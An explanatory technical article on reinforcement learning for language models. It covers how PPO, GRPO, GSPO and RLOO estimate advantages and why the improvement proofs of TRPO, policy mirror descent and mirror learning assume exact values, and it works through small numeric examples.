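# When accurate value and advantage estimates cannot be assumed: policy-update theory and critic-based reinforcement learning for language models

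## What do the critic and the policy update do when a language model is trained?

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, receives a score for each, and is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model, which is a separate network that imitates human preferences, or from a program that checks whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. The model being trained is called a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Theory that predates language models includes proofs that certain ways of updating a policy improve it at every step. These proofs assume that the advantage is known, where the advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. In language model training, the advantage has to be estimated, either with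 a critic (a network that learns to predict future reward) or by comparing several answers to the same prompt. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, points out that these estimates may not be accurate in the algorithms now used on language models. How much inaccurate estimates matter depends on where they enter the update and how training produces them.

### Text generation as a decision process

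In reinforcement learning theory, an agent in some state picks an action, may receive a reward, and moves to a new state. A language model fits this description in two ways, depending on what counts as an action.

At token level, every token (a word or a fragment of one) is an action. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds its token to the end, so the action fully determines the next state. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) sets up mathematical reasoning this way. Each token earns a reward of zero until the model stops, and then the finished answer is scored. Classical reinforcement learning often discounts a reward by multiplying it by a factor γ, a little below 1, for every step of delay. *VinePPO* sets γ = 1, so the final score counts in full however many tokens come before it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how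 training assigns credit to single actions, puts typical answers at about 500 tokens for easy mathematics and at 30,000 or more for hard competition problems.

PPO training on human preferences is a common exception to the rule that reward comes only at the end. It usually applies a small penalty at each token for drifting away from a reference model, which is normally the model from before reinforcement learning began. The examples below leave this penalty out.

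At the sequence level, the whole answer is one action. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that this description fits better because only complete answers receive a true reward. The prompt is then the only state, and the problem becomes a contextual bandit, in which the model receives a prompt, chooses an answer and gets a score, and the episode ends. If the model works over several turns, calling tools or talking to a user, each turn counts as one action, and the next state depends on what the tool or the user sends back.

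### Value, action value and advantage

The value V(s) of a state is the reward to expect if the current policy carries on from there. The action value Q(s, a) is the reward to expect if the model takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, V and Q are simply probabilities of success. Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the model has only two ways to begin. A quarter of the time its first token is "Pair": it goes on to match 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, and it gets the sum right 80% of the time. Otherwise it begins with "Add", grinds through the additions one by one, and gets the sum right 40% of the time. Then:

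- Q(prompt, "Pair") = 0.8 and Q(prompt, "Add") = 0.4
- V(prompt) = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5
- A(prompt, "Pair") = +0.3 and A(prompt, "Add") = −0.1

The advantages add up to zero when each is weighted by how often the model takes that action (0.25 × 0.3 − 0.75 × 0.1 = 0). This holds in every state because an action's advantage is its value minus the policy's average value in that state.

Since a token leads to exactly one next state, and no reward arrives in between, the advantage of a token is the change in value that it brings. The value is 0.5 before "Pair" and 0.8 after it, so the advantage of "Pair" is 0.3. Knowing V for every partial answer is therefore enough to calculate every advantage. But an error in the estimated value at one point in the text also causes errors in the estimated advantages of the tokens on either side.

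All these quantities depend on the current policy, so an accurate estimate can become wrong when training changes the policy. If training raises the share of answers that begin with "Pair" from a quarter to a half, V(prompt) rises to 0.6 and the advantage of "Pair" drops to 0.2, although pairing works as well as before.

### Two ways to update the policy

The simplest update rule is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. It changes the model's parameters in the direction

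g = average of [ ∇ log π(a | s) · Â(s, a) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and the hat on Â marks an estimate. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(a | s) makes the action more likely. The sign of the estimated advantage Â determines whether the update makes the action more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. Ahmadian and colleagues start with the plain reward in place of Â, then subtract a baseline, a number that does not depend on the action, because this makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average.

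For REINFORCE, it makes little difference whether each action is a token or a whole answer. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Treating the answer as one action with advantage Â therefore gives the same gradient as treating each token as an action with that same Â.

REINFORCE has a practical drawback. The average in the formula runs over samples from the current policy, so a batch of answers strictly supports only one step, and generating answers is expensive. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted several steps from each batch, and noted that repeating the plain update on old samples often changes the policy destructively. Their algorithm, PPO, works with the ratio of the new probability to the old one, r = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a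 | s), and maximises the average of

min( r · Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â )

The clip function limits r to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2. "Pair" has an old probability of 0.25 and a positive advantage, so the objective grows as the new probability rises to 0.30, where r reaches 1.2. Above 0.30 the objective is flat, and the sample contributes no gradient. "Add" has an old probability of 0.75 and a negative advantage, so the objective grows as the new probability falls to 0.60 and is flat below that.

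The minimum in the formula makes the clipping one-sided. If updates for other samples lower the probability of "Pair" to 0.18, r is 0.72 and the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, so the gradient still pushes the probability back up. Clipping therefore stops a sample from pushing its probability further once it has moved too far in the direction that Â favours, but still allows corrections. Updates for other samples can also push a probability outside the range, so clipping is not a hard limit.

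Clipping cannot correct errors in Â. If the estimate for "Add" were positive by mistake, the same rule would raise its probability from 0.75 towards 0.90, which is a moderate step in the wrong direction.

### What the critic learns

PPO in its standard form gets Â from a critic. For language models the critic is usually another copy of the language model, with the layer that outputs token probabilities replaced by one that outputs a single number. According to Kazemnejad and colleagues, it often starts from the model that supervised fine-tuning produced, or from the reward model if there is one. It then trains alongside the policy, on the squared error

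½ · ( V̂(s) − G )²

averaged over all the states in an answer, where V̂(s) is the critic's prediction and G is the reward that the model went on to collect from that state. With no discounting and a single reward at the end, G is the same number at every token, namely the final score. If an answer goes badly wrong in the middle and recovers, the training target for the bad stretch is still 1.

The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the targets, so if many answers passed through the same partial text, the critic would learn to predict the fraction that turned out right, which is the true value. But long answers rarely share more than their first few words. For most partial texts, the critic is trained on only one continuation and one score, so its accuracy depends on how well it generalises from similar texts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives this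 as one reason to do without a critic, noting that a score on the last token alone may make it hard to train a value function that is accurate at each token. Another reason is memory. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, and Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once during PPO training (the policy, the reference model, the critic and the reward model).

To get from predicted values to advantages, PPO uses generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, which comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the one-step change in predicted value, plus any reward that arrives at that step:

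δ(t) = reward(t) + V̂(next state) − V̂(current state)

and adds up the present change and all later ones, with weights that fade:

Â(t) = δ(t) + λ · δ(t+1) + λ² · δ(t+2) + …

(With discounting, γ multiplies the next state's value and γλ replaces λ in the sum.) The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much the estimate relies on the critic.

In the earlier example of the sum from 1 to 100, we can keep the arithmetic short by counting everything after "Pair" as one more action. Suppose the critic correctly estimates the prompt's value as 0.5 but estimates the value after "Pair" as 0.6 when the true value is 0.8. The first change is 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1. The second is 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 if the answer is right and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 if it is wrong.

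With λ = 0, the estimate for "Pair" is always +0.1, so it has no noise, but it is too low by 0.2, the critic's full error. With λ = 1, the 0.6 cancels out of the sum, leaving the final score minus the predicted value of the prompt, which is +0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. These estimates are noisy, but because four in five answers are right, they average exactly 0.3, the true advantage. For values of λ in between, the average estimate is 0.1 + 0.2λ, so λ = 0.5 gives half the error of λ = 0 and half the noise of λ = 1.

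Bias in an estimate is worse than noise because collecting more samples averages out noise but doesn't remove bias. The GAE paper warns that bias can make an algorithm fail to converge or settle on a poor solution. It also explains that discounting biases the gradient however accurate the critic is, whereas a λ below 1 does so only if the critic is inaccurate.

### Estimating the advantage from a group of answers

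The alternative is to drop the critic and let the model's other answers do its work. For each prompt the model writes a group of G answers, and the average of their scores serves as an estimate of V(prompt). The group-relative advantage of answer i is, in its basic form,

Â(i) = R(i) − mean of R(1), …, R(G)

where R(i) is that answer's reward. Say the model answers the sum four times and gets it right once. The mean is 0.25, so the right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The true value of the prompt was 0.5, and a group of four can easily miss by that much, so larger groups help. The training run in *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because its advantage rests entirely on the comparison.

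RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, varies the basic form by comparing each answer with the mean of the others only, so that an answer's own score does not affect its baseline. In the example, this gives +1 for the right answer and −1/3 for each wrong one. The result equals the basic form multiplied by G/(G − 1), here 4/3, so leaving out the answer's own score changes the scale of the estimates but not their ranking. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLOO's estimate as unbiased, which is correct for the advantage of the whole answer.

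GRPO (group relative policy optimization) and GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) subtract the group mean and then divide by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.43 in the example, giving advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. Hu and colleagues call this step group-variance normalization, although both formulas divide by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is small for prompts where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, so dividing by it gives those prompts more weight. When all the answers in a group get the same score, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

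GRPO gives every token in an answer the advantage estimated for the whole answer. If a correct answer begins with "Add", GRPO treats that token as a good move, like every other token in the answer.

| Algorithm | Advantage estimate | Update rule | Unit of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | GAE, from a learned critic | Clipped | Token |
| RLOO | Reward minus the mean of the other answers | REINFORCE | Whole answer |
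| GRPO | Reward minus group mean, divided by group standard deviation | Clipped | Token |
| GSPO | Same as GRPO | Clipped | Whole answer |

GRPO and GSPO use the same advantage estimator and differ only in the ratio they clip. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to using a separate ratio for each token when the reward is for the whole answer. Their ratio is the new probability of the entire answer divided by the old one, raised to the power of one over the answer's length, which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. They clip GSPO's ratio once it falls 0.0003 below 1 or rises 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. Because 1.0004 to the power of 1,000 is about 1.49, a 1,000-token answer can still become about 49% more likely before clipping takes effect.

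A name in the table can refer to more than one formula. *DeepSeekMath* writes GRPO with one ratio per token, as in the table, while the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes it with a single ratio for the whole output and no correction for length. A claim about GRPO may therefore hold for only one of these formulas.

Researchers often call such an algorithm the backbone of a training method. *ACLArena* (2026), for instance, a study of agents that go through several successive training stages, uses GSPO as its "RL backbone" throughout. Each backbone combines two separable parts, an advantage estimate and a policy update. Both the clipped update and REINFORCE can use any number as Â, whether it comes from a critic or a group of answers. PPO's clipped objective could, for example, use RLOO's leave-one-out estimate. Hu and colleagues classify algorithms by these two parts and find no existing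 one that pairs GAE with REINFORCE. They see little merit in that pairing, since it would keep the overhead of a critic without clipping to restrain the update. Ahmadian and colleagues came close to it, though, when they trained PPO without clipping.

The distinction between the estimator and the update rule matters because the improvement proofs are about the update rule and assume that the estimator's output is exact.

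## What do the convergence theorems promise, and where do they need the true advantage?

An update uses answers sampled from the old policy because the new policy has not generated any yet. A proof that the update is an improvement must therefore link the new policy's expected reward to quantities that belong to the old policy. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the identity that provides this link, now called the performance difference lemma, in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. The standard improvement proofs use or rederive this lemma, which holds only for the true advantage.

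### The performance difference lemma

Write J(π) for the expected reward of a policy π. Then

J(π_new) = J(π_old) + average of [ A_old(s₀, a₀) + γ · A_old(s₁, a₁) + γ² · A_old(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The states and actions come from the new policy, but A_old is the advantage under the old one. (Kakade and Langford write the sum as an average over the states that the new policy visits, which puts a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in front.)

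The proof is short for a language model that writes a single answer, with γ = 1. A token's advantage is the change in value it brings, so when we add up the advantages over an answer, the intermediate values cancel and leave the final score minus V_old(prompt). The final score averages to J(π_new) over the new policy's answers, and V_old(prompt) averages to J(π_old) over prompts, so the expected sum of advantages is J(π_new) − J(π_old). When chance affects the next state, the same cancellation holds on average.

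In the earlier example of the sum from 1 to 100, raising the share of "Pair" from a quarter to a half took the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.6. The lemma gives the same gain from the old advantages: 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. The later tokens add nothing, because a policy's average advantage over its own actions is zero.

It follows that if the new policy's actions have an average A_old of at least zero in every state, the new policy cannot be worse than the old one. Classical policy iteration meets this condition by always picking an action with the largest advantage. But *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) points out that estimation errors will typically make the average negative in some states, and then the lemma alone does not guarantee that the new policy is at least as good as the old one.

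### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford wanted a guarantee for a candidate policy π′ that chooses better actions in most states but not in all. Their method, conservative policy iteration, mixes a little of the candidate into the old policy:

π_new(a | s) = (1 − α) · π_old(a | s) + α · π′(a | s)

They judge the candidate by its policy advantage 𝔸, which is the average of A_old over the actions that π′ would choose in the states that the old policy visits. The lemma, however, requires the states that the new policy visits. To bound the difference, Kakade and Langford treat the mixture as a coin toss at every step. The chance that the coin has not yet landed on π′ after t steps is (1 − α)^t, and until it does, the new policy goes through the same states as the old one. The gain therefore grows in proportion to α, but for small α the possible damage grows only with α²:

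J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ α/(1 − γ) · [ 𝔸 − 2αγM / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ]

where M is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of π′. Kakade and Langford scale all values by 1 − γ, so that none exceeds R, the largest possible reward for a single step. On that scale, choosing α = (1 − γ)𝔸/4R guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/8R. These are very cautious steps. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and a policy advantage of 0.1, α is 1/400 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

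Kakade and Langford's theorem, unlike the later ones, allows for estimation error. Their algorithm estimates each candidate's policy advantage to a set accuracy from fresh samples, and stops once the estimate is too small to trust. With high probability, every update before that point improves the policy. Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) write in *Reliable Critics* that conservative policy iteration and TRPO both need accurate action values for every state and action. That is true of the TRPO theorem, but Kakade and Langford's needs only advantages that are accurate on average over the states visited. In exchange, their algorithm must be able to restart from states the designer chooses, the guaranteed improvement is in the reward from those states, and the final policy can fall short of the optimum.

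### The trust-region bound

Mixtures of policies are awkward for neural networks, because the mixture of two networks is not itself a network of the same size. TRPO, short for trust region policy optimization, came from extending the bound to any new policy. Schulman and colleagues replace the true objective with a surrogate:

L(π_new) = J(π_old) + Σ_s ρ_old(s) · Σ_a π_new(a | s) · A_old(s, a)

where ρ_old(s) counts the old policy's visits to state s, with later visits discounted. The surrogate would equal J(π_new) if the new policy visited each state as often as the old one. How far off it can be depends on how much the policy has changed, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if they are identical. Their bound is

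J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C · D_max, with C = 4γ · A_max / (1 − γ)²

Here D_max is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage.

Monotonic improvement follows in two more steps. If the policy doesn't change, the right-hand side equals J(π_old), because the divergence and the average advantage are both zero. The maximum of the right-hand side is therefore at least J(π_old), and J(π_new) is at least as high as that maximum. Schulman and colleagues state that they "assume exact evaluation of the advantage values" in the algorithm, which begins each round by computing the advantage of every action in every state.

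The penalty is large for long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 39,600, so even at a KL divergence of 0.0001 the penalty is about 4 units of reward. At γ = 1, the usual choice for mathematical reasoning, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. For undiscounted answers of T tokens, the same argument holds with T(T − 1)/2 in place of γ/(1 − γ)², which is about 125,000 for an answer of 500 tokens. When the whole answer is one action, T is 1 and the penalty is zero. The surrogate is then exact because the only state is the prompt, which the policy does not influence.

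The theorem behind TRPO applies to maximising the surrogate minus a penalty on the largest KL divergence, but the algorithm maximises the surrogate subject to a limit on the average KL divergence. In the later PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues explain that no single penalty weight worked well across problems, or even throughout one training run. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) derives a weaker guarantee for updates that use a limit instead of a penalty, bounding how far the reward can fall in one update.

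Papers on language models still cite the original bound. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states it with the largest divergence over all prompts, then optimises with an average over the batch. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) says that raising the surrogate guarantees improvement as long as the policy does not move too far. The bound also requires the surrogate to rise by at least as much as the penalty.

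### Policy mirror descent

Policy mirror descent, a closely related family of methods, updates each state separately. In state s, it chooses the action probabilities p that maximise

η · Σ_a p(a) · Q_old(s, a) − D(p, π_old)

where η is the step size and D measures the distance from the old policy. If D is the KL divergence of p from π_old, the solution has a closed form:

π_new(a | s) = π_old(a | s) · exp(η · Q_old(s, a)) / Z(s)

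Z(s) is the sum of the numerators over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. (Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward, so the exponent there has a minus sign. The normaliser printed there leaves out the old probabilities, which looks like a slip.)

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats a language model's whole answers as the actions and proves the formula by rearranging terms. The quantity to maximise is log Z(s) minus the KL divergence of p from the distribution in the formula. Z(s) does not depend on p, so the best p is the one that makes this divergence zero. Under the formula, an action with zero probability stays at zero. Subtracting the same number from every action value in a state scales the numerator and Z(s) by the same factor, which leaves the distribution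 unchanged. The advantage can therefore replace Q.

For example, if a state has two equally likely actions with true values 0.6 and 0.5, the expected reward is 0.55. With η = 5, the weights are exp(3) ≈ 20.1 and exp(2.5) ≈ 12.2. The new probabilities are 0.622 and 0.378, and the expected reward rises to about 0.562.

That the reward rises is no accident. Taking logarithms in the closed form and comparing the averages under the two policies gives, in every state,

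Σ_a [π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s)] · Q_old(s, a) = (1/η) · [ KL(π_new, π_old) + KL(π_old, π_new) ]

The left-hand side is the new policy's average advantage, and the right-hand side cannot be negative. The expected reward therefore cannot fall, by the performance difference lemma. Xiao proves the corresponding inequality for a wider class of distances.

Other results bound how fast this family converges. Xiao shows that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough constant step size, the policy's value is within 2/((k + 1)(1 − γ)²) of the optimum after k updates. In *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent*, Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023) let the step size adapt and grow, and prove that the gap is then at most 2γ^k/(1 − γ). They also construct problems on which no choice of step sizes can shrink the gap faster than by a factor of γ per update in the early rounds.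 They call the method "exact" because it uses the true action values.

With exact values, though, there is little reason to hold the update back. In the two-action example, every increase in η gives a better policy, and the expected reward approaches 0.6 as η grows. Johnson and colleagues write that the reason for limiting the update was that policy iteration is unstable when its values are inexact. Their main theorems assume exact values, so they don't cover the problem that the penalty was meant to address.

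### The mirror learning theorem

PPO fits neither of these theories well, since its clipped objective puts no firm limit on how far the policy can move. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, set out to find a class of algorithms that includes PPO as it stands and has guarantees of its own. An algorithm in this class has three components that its designer can choose:

- The drift function 𝔇(π_new | s) is the cost of moving from the old policy to the new one in state s. It must never be negative, and at the old policy both its value and its slope must be zero. It need not be convex or behave like a distance, and it may be zero everywhere.
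- The neighbourhood operator 𝒩 gives the set of policies among which the update may choose. This set must be compact (closed and bounded) and change continuously with the old policy. It must also contain every policy within some positive distance of the old one.
- The sampling distribution β gives each state its weight in the objective. It must be positive in every state and change continuously with the policy.

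A further distribution, ν, can weight the drift differently from the rest of the objective. PPO uses the same weights for both, and the formulas are simpler if we do the same. The update is then

π_new = the policy in 𝒩(π_old) that maximises Σ_s β(s) · [ Σ_a π_new(a | s) · Q_old(s, a) − 𝔇(π_new | s) ]

Kuba and colleagues prove that if an algorithm repeats this update, the expected reward rises each time by at least the average drift over the starting states. They call this strict monotonic improvement, although the guaranteed rise is zero when the average drift is zero. They also prove, without giving a rate, that the values and the expected reward converge to the optimum and that every limit point of the sequence of policies is optimal.

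Mirror learning's conditions are loose enough to cover most known methods. With zero drift and no restriction on the neighbourhood, the update is policy iteration. With a KL divergence as the drift, it is mirror descent. TRPO has zero drift and a neighbourhood of all policies within its KL limit. A version of PPO from the original paper does not meet the conditions, because it raises or lowers the weight of its KL penalty by a fixed factor after each update, which makes the penalty discontinuous. Kuba and colleagues suggest that this is why it did worse than clipping.

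### PPO's drift function

To show that clipping fits the framework, we need the identity min(x, y) = x − max(0, x − y). Let x be r · A, with r the probability ratio as before, and let y be clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A. PPO's objective for one action becomes

r · A − max(0, [r − clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)] · A)

Now average over actions from the old policy. Multiplying by r reweights these actions as if the new policy had chosen them, so the first term becomes the new policy's average advantage, as the mirror learning update requires. The rest must be the drift:

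𝔇(π_new | s) = average over a from π_old of max(0, [r − clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)] · A_old(s, a))

The maximum keeps the drift from being negative. While every ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, clipping changes nothing and the drift is zero, so its value and slope are both zero at the old policy. It therefore meets all the conditions on a drift function.

In the example of the sum, subtracting this drift gives three different policies the same objective. With ε = 0.2, suppose the probability of "Pair" rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The average advantage is then 0.10. The drift is 0.25 × (2 − 1.2) × 0.3 = 0.06 for "Pair", plus 0.01 for "Add", whose ratio has fallen to 0.67, so the objective is 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03. If the probability of "Pair" rises only to 0.4, the average advantage is 0.06 and the drift is 0.03, so the objective is again 0.03. A policy that always starts with "Pair" also has an objective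 of 0.03.

Above 0.4, the drift exactly cancels any further gain, so every probability from 0.4 to 1 maximises PPO's objective. All of these policies improve on the old one, as the theorem requires, but some are very far from it. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) also notes that the clipped objective qualifies as a drift but has no formal trust region.

Kuba and colleagues suggest that PPO's success in practice is a direct consequence of these theoretical properties. Their evidence for this is thin. They tested the theorem on three toy problems, the largest a five-by-five grid, with one random seed per algorithm. The expected reward rose steadily to the optimum, but none of the four drifts they tried was PPO's clipped drift. More importantly, the theorem applies to an update that uses the true Q_old, whereas PPO in practice uses an estimate.

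### The line of the proof that needs the true advantage

The proof of monotonic improvement has two parts. In the first, Kuba and colleagues show that the update does at least as well as the old policy in each state separately:

Σ_a π_new(a | s) · Q_old(s, a) − 𝔇(π_new | s) ≥ V_old(s)

Suppose the inequality failed in some state. Then we could restore the old action probabilities in that state only. The resulting policy would be no further from the old policy than the updated one is, so it would still be in the neighbourhood. It would also score higher than the updated policy, because the state has positive weight. But the update chooses the highest-scoring policy in the neighbourhood, so the inequality must hold in every state.

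This argument also explains an apparent conflict over TRPO. Kuba and colleagues say that it guarantees improvement, but *Constrained Policy Optimization* only limits how much worse an update can make the policy. Mirror learning lets the probabilities in one state change while those in all other states stay fixed. *Constrained Policy Optimization* considers the policies that a given set of parameters can express, and with a neural network, restoring the probabilities in one state usually changes those in others.

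This first part does not depend on Q_old being correct. If we replace Q_old on both sides with any other function of state and action, the updated policy still does at least as well as the old one, as measured by that function.

The second part turns this into a statement about real reward. Write E_new for the average over actions from the new policy and over the next state s′:

1. V_new(s) − V_old(s) = E_new[reward + γ · V_new(s′)] − V_old(s)
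2. = E_new[reward + γ · V_old(s′)] − V_old(s) + γ · E_new[V_new(s′) − V_old(s′)]
3. = E_new[Q_old(s, a)] − V_old(s) + γ · E_new[V_new(s′) − V_old(s′)] ← requires the true action value
4. ≥ 𝔇(π_new | s) + γ · E_new[V_new(s′) − V_old(s′)]

Line 1 is the definition of value, and line 2 adds and subtracts the same term. Line 3 replaces "reward plus the discounted old value of the next state" with Q_old. The true action value equals the average of that sum by definition, but an estimate may not. The first two terms of line 3 together are the new policy's average true advantage. Line 4 applies the inequality from the first part, which is valid only if that inequality used the same Q_old.

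Finally, let m be the smallest value of V_new − V_old over all states. Since the drift is not negative, line 4 gives m ≥ γm, so m ≥ 0 when γ is below 1. Kuba and colleagues also allow γ = 1 in their definitions, but this last step fails there. We can easily repair it for a language model's answers, which end after a limited number of tokens. The difference is zero once the answer is complete, so we can apply line 4 to the last token, then to the one before it, and so on back to the prompt.

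With an estimate Q̂ in place of Q_old, the first part guarantees that E_new[Q̂] is at least E_old[Q̂] plus the drift. What line 4 needs is the same inequality for the true values. The two differ by

Σ_a [π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s)] · [Q̂(s, a) − Q_old(s, a)]

If this is larger than the gain that the estimates indicate, the true average advantage in that state is negative. The drift function does not prevent this. If we replace A_old with an estimate in PPO's drift, the drift is still never negative and still flat around the old policy, so it remains valid, and only the main term, the average advantage, is wrong.

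The other two proofs have the same weak point. In policy mirror descent, the closed-form update raises the average of whatever values we give it, but those values must be true for the performance difference lemma to imply a rise in reward. In TRPO, we can maximise the right-hand side of the bound using any advantage estimates, but the bound itself comes from the lemma, so it requires the true advantage.

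The proof that mirror learning reaches the optimum also uses the true values. These values rise and cannot exceed a maximum, so they converge, and the update must leave any limiting policy unchanged. If some action still had a positive advantage under such a policy, a small shift towards that action would raise the average advantage in proportion to the size of the shift. The drift would hardly change, because its slope is zero at the current policy. The update would therefore change the policy, which is a contradiction. So no action has a positive advantage, and the policy is optimal. With estimates, it follows only that no action has a positive estimated advantage.

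Kuba and colleagues define the update using the true Q_old, so they do not list accurate values as a separate condition. Hu and colleagues state the assumption explicitly in Appendix A of *SeeUPO*: "mirror learning assumes an accurate estimation of the value function or advantage function". In their comparison of algorithms, they say that PPO converges, assuming a perfect value function. The theorem also assumes that each update finds the exact maximum, that every state has a positive chance of being sampled, and that the policy can change in one state without changing in others.

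The two-action example shows what happens when only the accuracy assumption fails. Suppose the true values are still 0.6 and 0.5, but the estimates are swapped. With η = 5, the update gives the better action a probability of 0.378 and the worse one 0.622, so the expected reward falls from 0.55 to about 0.538. Calculated from the swapped estimates, the expected reward rises by 0.012, the same as the true gain from the correct update. The KL divergence from the old policy is also the same, so a limit on the size of the update would affect both updates equally.

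With smaller steps, the expected reward still falls, but by less. With η = 1, it falls to 0.5475. PPO's clipped objective with ε = 0.2 reaches its maximum once the worse action has a probability of 0.6, where the expected reward is 0.54. If the estimates stay swapped for ten updates with η = 5, the better action's probability drops to 0.7% and the expected reward to about 0.501.

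## Were the estimates accurate in classical reinforcement learning, and what did errors cost?

Hu and colleagues say the accuracy assumption is "readily satisfied in classical reinforcement learning", citing only Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (1998). This is fair for problems with plenty of data and few enough states to store a separate value for each, but wrong for the neural networks that TRPO and PPO were built to train. Some older theorems cover the cases in between. They allow the critic to be inaccurate, but their guarantees are weaker.

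### Tables of states

On a five-by-five grid, like the one in the mirror learning tests, a program can keep a table with one value estimate for each of the 25 states. The Monte Carlo method sets each estimate to the average reward that followed the policy's visits to that state. By the law of large numbers, this average converges to the true value. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the true value is 0.5, 2,500 visits give a standard error of 0.01. Doing this for all 25 states takes 62,500 visits, which is little work for a computer.

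Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait for the final reward. After each step it changes the entry for the state just left:

V̂(s) ← V̂(s) + α · [ reward + γ · V̂(next state) − V̂(s) ]

The step size α sets how far the entry moves, and the term in square brackets is the δ from which GAE builds its estimates. The target contains another entry of the table, which may itself be wrong, but discounting reduces the effect of that error. If every entry is within some distance of its true value, the average target is within γ times that distance of the true value. With α = 1 and exact averages, each sweep through the table therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 about 230 sweeps are enough to cut it tenfold. With sampled steps, TD learning still converges if the policy keeps returning to every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

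Both results apply to a fixed policy with unlimited data, but the improvement theorems need exact values at every update, just after the policy has changed. So even a table satisfies the assumption only approximately, and its estimates can still rank two actions of nearly equal value in the wrong order. Here, "readily satisfied" can mean that more simulation makes the error as small as we like.

The amount of simulation depends on the size of the table. Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, study endless tasks in which the aim is the best average reward per step. They prove that estimating the values in a table to accuracy ε takes a number of samples at least proportional to

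t_mix² · |S| · (|A| + t_mix) / ε²

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and t_mix is roughly the number of steps after which the starting state no longer matters. Their own critic matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so there is little left to gain from a cleverer one. Halving the error takes four times the data, and doubling the number of states takes twice the data. That is affordable for a grid. A table with a row for every partial text that a language model might write would hardly ever see the same row twice.

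### Linear and compatible critics

A critic for a large problem has to generalise from the states it has seen to those it has not. The simplest kind describes each state by a list of features and predicts a weighted sum of them. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD learning with such a linear critic converges if the states come from running the policy itself. The limit is usually not the true value function, because no weighted sum of the features may equal it. If the best possible weights leave an error of e (the root mean square over the states visited), then the error of the learned critic is at most

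(1 − γλ) / (1 − γ) · e

The parameter λ plays the same role as in GAE. At λ = 1, the learned critic is as accurate as its features allow, with a remaining error e. At γ = 0.99, the bound on the critic's error is about 6e for λ = 0.95 and 100e for λ = 0. Reducing e requires better features rather than more data. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a nonlinear critic whose predictions grow without limit under TD learning, so their theorem can't be assumed to hold for neural networks.

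A wrong critic can nevertheless produce exactly the right gradient. Sutton, McAllester, Singh and Mansour (1999) proved this in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, for a critic f(s, a) that meets two conditions. Its weights w must minimise the average squared error over the states and actions of the current policy, which implies that

average of [ (Q(s, a) − f(s, a)) · ∇_w f(s, a) ] = 0

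The critic must also be "compatible" with the policy, meaning that ∇_w f(s, a) equals ∇ log π(a | s). Substituting ∇ log π(a | s) for ∇_w f(s, a) in the equation shows that using f instead of Q leaves the REINFORCE gradient unchanged.

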